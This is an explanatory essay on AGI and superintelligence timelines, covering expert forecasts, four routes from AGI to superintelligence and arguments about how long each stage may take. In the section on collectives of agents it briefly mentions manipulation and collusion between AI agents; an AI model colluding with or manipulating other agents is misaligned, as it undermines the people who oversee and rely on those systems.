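The Forecasting Research Institute questioned a panel of experts between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI, as reported in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), was a system that outperforms the top 10 per cent of experts at 90 per cent of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The experts' median date was 2050, and the median for superforecasters, people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments, was 2047.

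Both dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Someone who accepted that figure, and gave a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2050 if it arrives before 2100, would put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 at 40 per cent and would reach 50 per cent only at a later date.

The panel's AGI is much harder to build than Legg's minimal AGI, which doesn't have to match experts at anything, so the panel's date of 2050 doesn't contradict Legg's date of 2028. But different definitions can't explain the whole gap. Legg expected full AGI in the early 2030s, and a machine that covered the full range of human cognition could surely outperform most experts at most non-physical work, though perhaps not at the required price. Unless cost makes an enormous difference, he and the median expert disagree by well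 over a decade about when machines will be able to do this work. The RAND researchers likewise found that people often disagree about dates even when they share a definition and have the same data.

Some forecasters predict a narrower event than AGI. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project forecast 2028 for an automated coder, an AI system that could replace the programmers at a leading AI company. He could be right even if minimal AGI were still ten years away.

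At the other extreme, the investor Nathan Benaich predicted "AGI 2027" in his annual *State of AI Report* in October 2026. Lee points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI, although the report grades its own predictions each year and requires any with several conditions to meet all of them. Because "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check, anyone who accepts Brockman's view of Astra could already count it as correct, while anyone who uses Hassabis's January definition could count it as wrong at the end of 2027.

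The forecasters' past results give some reason to expect earlier dates than 2047 and 2050. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public greatly underestimated that progress, and AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic, and Todd suggests that what they promised in six months tended to take six to 18 months. But 18 months is a short record, and a group that underestimated the fastest-improving abilities could still be right about the slowest.

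### Four routes to superintelligence

The time between stages depends on how AI gets from one to the next. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from an AGI of median human ability to superintelligence. They expect progress on several at once, and progress on one could speed up another. Full AGI lies between these two stages, so obstacles on these routes could delay it as well as superintelligence.

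**Scaling** means using more computing power, more data and larger models. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by 3. Multiplying these gives the yearly growth in "effective compute", a factor of about 11, which they round down to 10. If spending stopped growing, effective compute would still grow by a factor of at least 4 a year. The table shows how long it would take to reach two invented targets at these rates and at a slower one.

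| Extra effective compute needed for the next stage | At 10 times a year | At 4 times a year | At 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times as much | 3 years | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1 million times as much | 6 years | 10 years | 20 years |

Nobody knows how much more effective compute is needed, or whether any amount would be enough. If ability rose in proportion to effective compute, it would grow exponentially. If each equal improvement needed ten times as much effective compute as the last, ability would rise by only one step a year. Developers may also run out of high-quality text later this decade. Training on model-written text can make today's systems worse, although a more capable system might create good data through simulations or by acting in the world. *Что будет после AGI* (2026), a report on a later essay by Genewein, adds that physical infrastructure may limit growth.

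New paradigms would change how AI systems learn. Present systems have trouble with continual learning, modelling the world, making decisions and inventing new concepts, and researchers disagree about whether the current approach can overcome these weaknesses. Genewein and colleagues see some theoretical support for the view that it can, though they call the argument neither complete nor conclusive. They reason that training a model to predict enormous amounts of varied data roughly approximates the part of AIXI that predicts the world, and that developers could add planning. A missing idea could come next month or in thirty years, which makes its timing hard to forecast, but laboratories would have more reason to look for one if scaling stalled.

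Collectives of agents could form soon after the first AGI, because its owners could copy it along with everything it had learned. The copies could also share new experience far faster than people can. If one copy spent a month learning a hospital's computer system, the others might not need to. But coordination gets harder as a group grows. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while a thousand can form 499,500, too many for every agent to consult every other about everything. A hierarchy reduces the number of conversations, but a manager's mistake can then mislead everyone below. According to *Что будет после AGI*, Genewein also mentions manipulation and collusion between agents.

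**Recursive improvement** means that AI helps to build better AI, which then helps to build even better AI. It might improve code, training methods, data or computer chips. DeepMind's game-playing program AlphaZero, for example, reached superhuman strength by learning from its own games. The clear result of each game showed which changes helped. A new idea in philosophy or a plan for a school is much harder to judge, and an AI that judged its own work badly could make itself worse. Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”* reports Genewein's warning that recursive improvement can stall when evaluation is unreliable.

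Small differences in how quickly research gets easier or harder would greatly change how long this route takes. Suppose the next stage requires ability, on some suitable measure, to double ten times, and that the first doubling takes a year. If the rest also take a year each, the stage is ten years away. If each takes 20 per cent less time than the one before, all ten take about four and a half years, and infinitely many would take only five. If each takes 20 per cent longer, ten doublings take about 26 years. An observer would have trouble telling these cases apart in the first two years. Infinitely many doublings can't happen, because shortages of energy, materials or good ideas would slow the process first, but nobody knows how soon.

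### The case for a short interval

One reason to expect full AGI soon after minimal AGI is that some exceptional abilities seem to be arriving before minimal AGI. Inc. Russia reports that on 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, published a proof, prepared with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. The original proof had more than 17 million lines of Lean. By 27 November Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had completed a series of technical checks, and the proof had passed all the main tests. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, had not yet recognised the proof.

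Five days after the proof appeared, the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran presented an 83-page paper on a new mathematical approach to quantum gravity that he developed with GPT-6 Astra. Physicists are still debating the approach. If it succeeds, it will be closer to the kind of theory Hassabis asks for than a proof of an old conjecture is.

The first minimal AGI would also be better at AI research than its name suggests. A typical adult can't improve a language model, but Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. If programming were one of them, as seems likely, a laboratory could immediately set thousands of copies to work on the next system, and all four routes might then speed up together.

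### The case for a long one

The November results are weaker evidence for full AGI than they seem. A person worked with the model on both, and Inc. Russia doesn't separate the person's contributions from the model's. Mathematicians had also been asking about the Riemann hypothesis for more than 160 years, so the model didn't have to come up with that question. Neither result shows that a machine has scientific taste. It can take years to find out whether a question was a good one, so unreliable evaluation is an obstacle to full AGI as well as to recursive improvement.

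The time that construction and experiments take would also slow a very large artificial workforce. If thousands of copies produced ideas a hundred times faster but had to test them in the same few laboratories, most of the ideas would have to wait. Legg expects AI to take several years to overcome its weaknesses because people are still better at a "long tail" of cognitive tasks. The last of these tasks could take longer to master than all the others.

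The case for a short interval between minimal and full AGI seems stronger, mainly because AI systems have gained exceptional abilities in mathematics before some ordinary ones. Legg's three to six years is a reasonable guess, and a shorter interval would not be surprising. There is much less evidence about the step from full AGI to superintelligence. Legg wondered whether it would take "a decade or two decades", but didn't answer.

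The length of that second interval also depends on whether an ASI must beat groups of experts on speed as well as quality, as Genewein and colleagues suggest. A machine might soon design better medicines than the experts could, but if their ten-year project included a five-year trial on patients, the machine couldn't finish the project in one year unless it could predict the trial's result.
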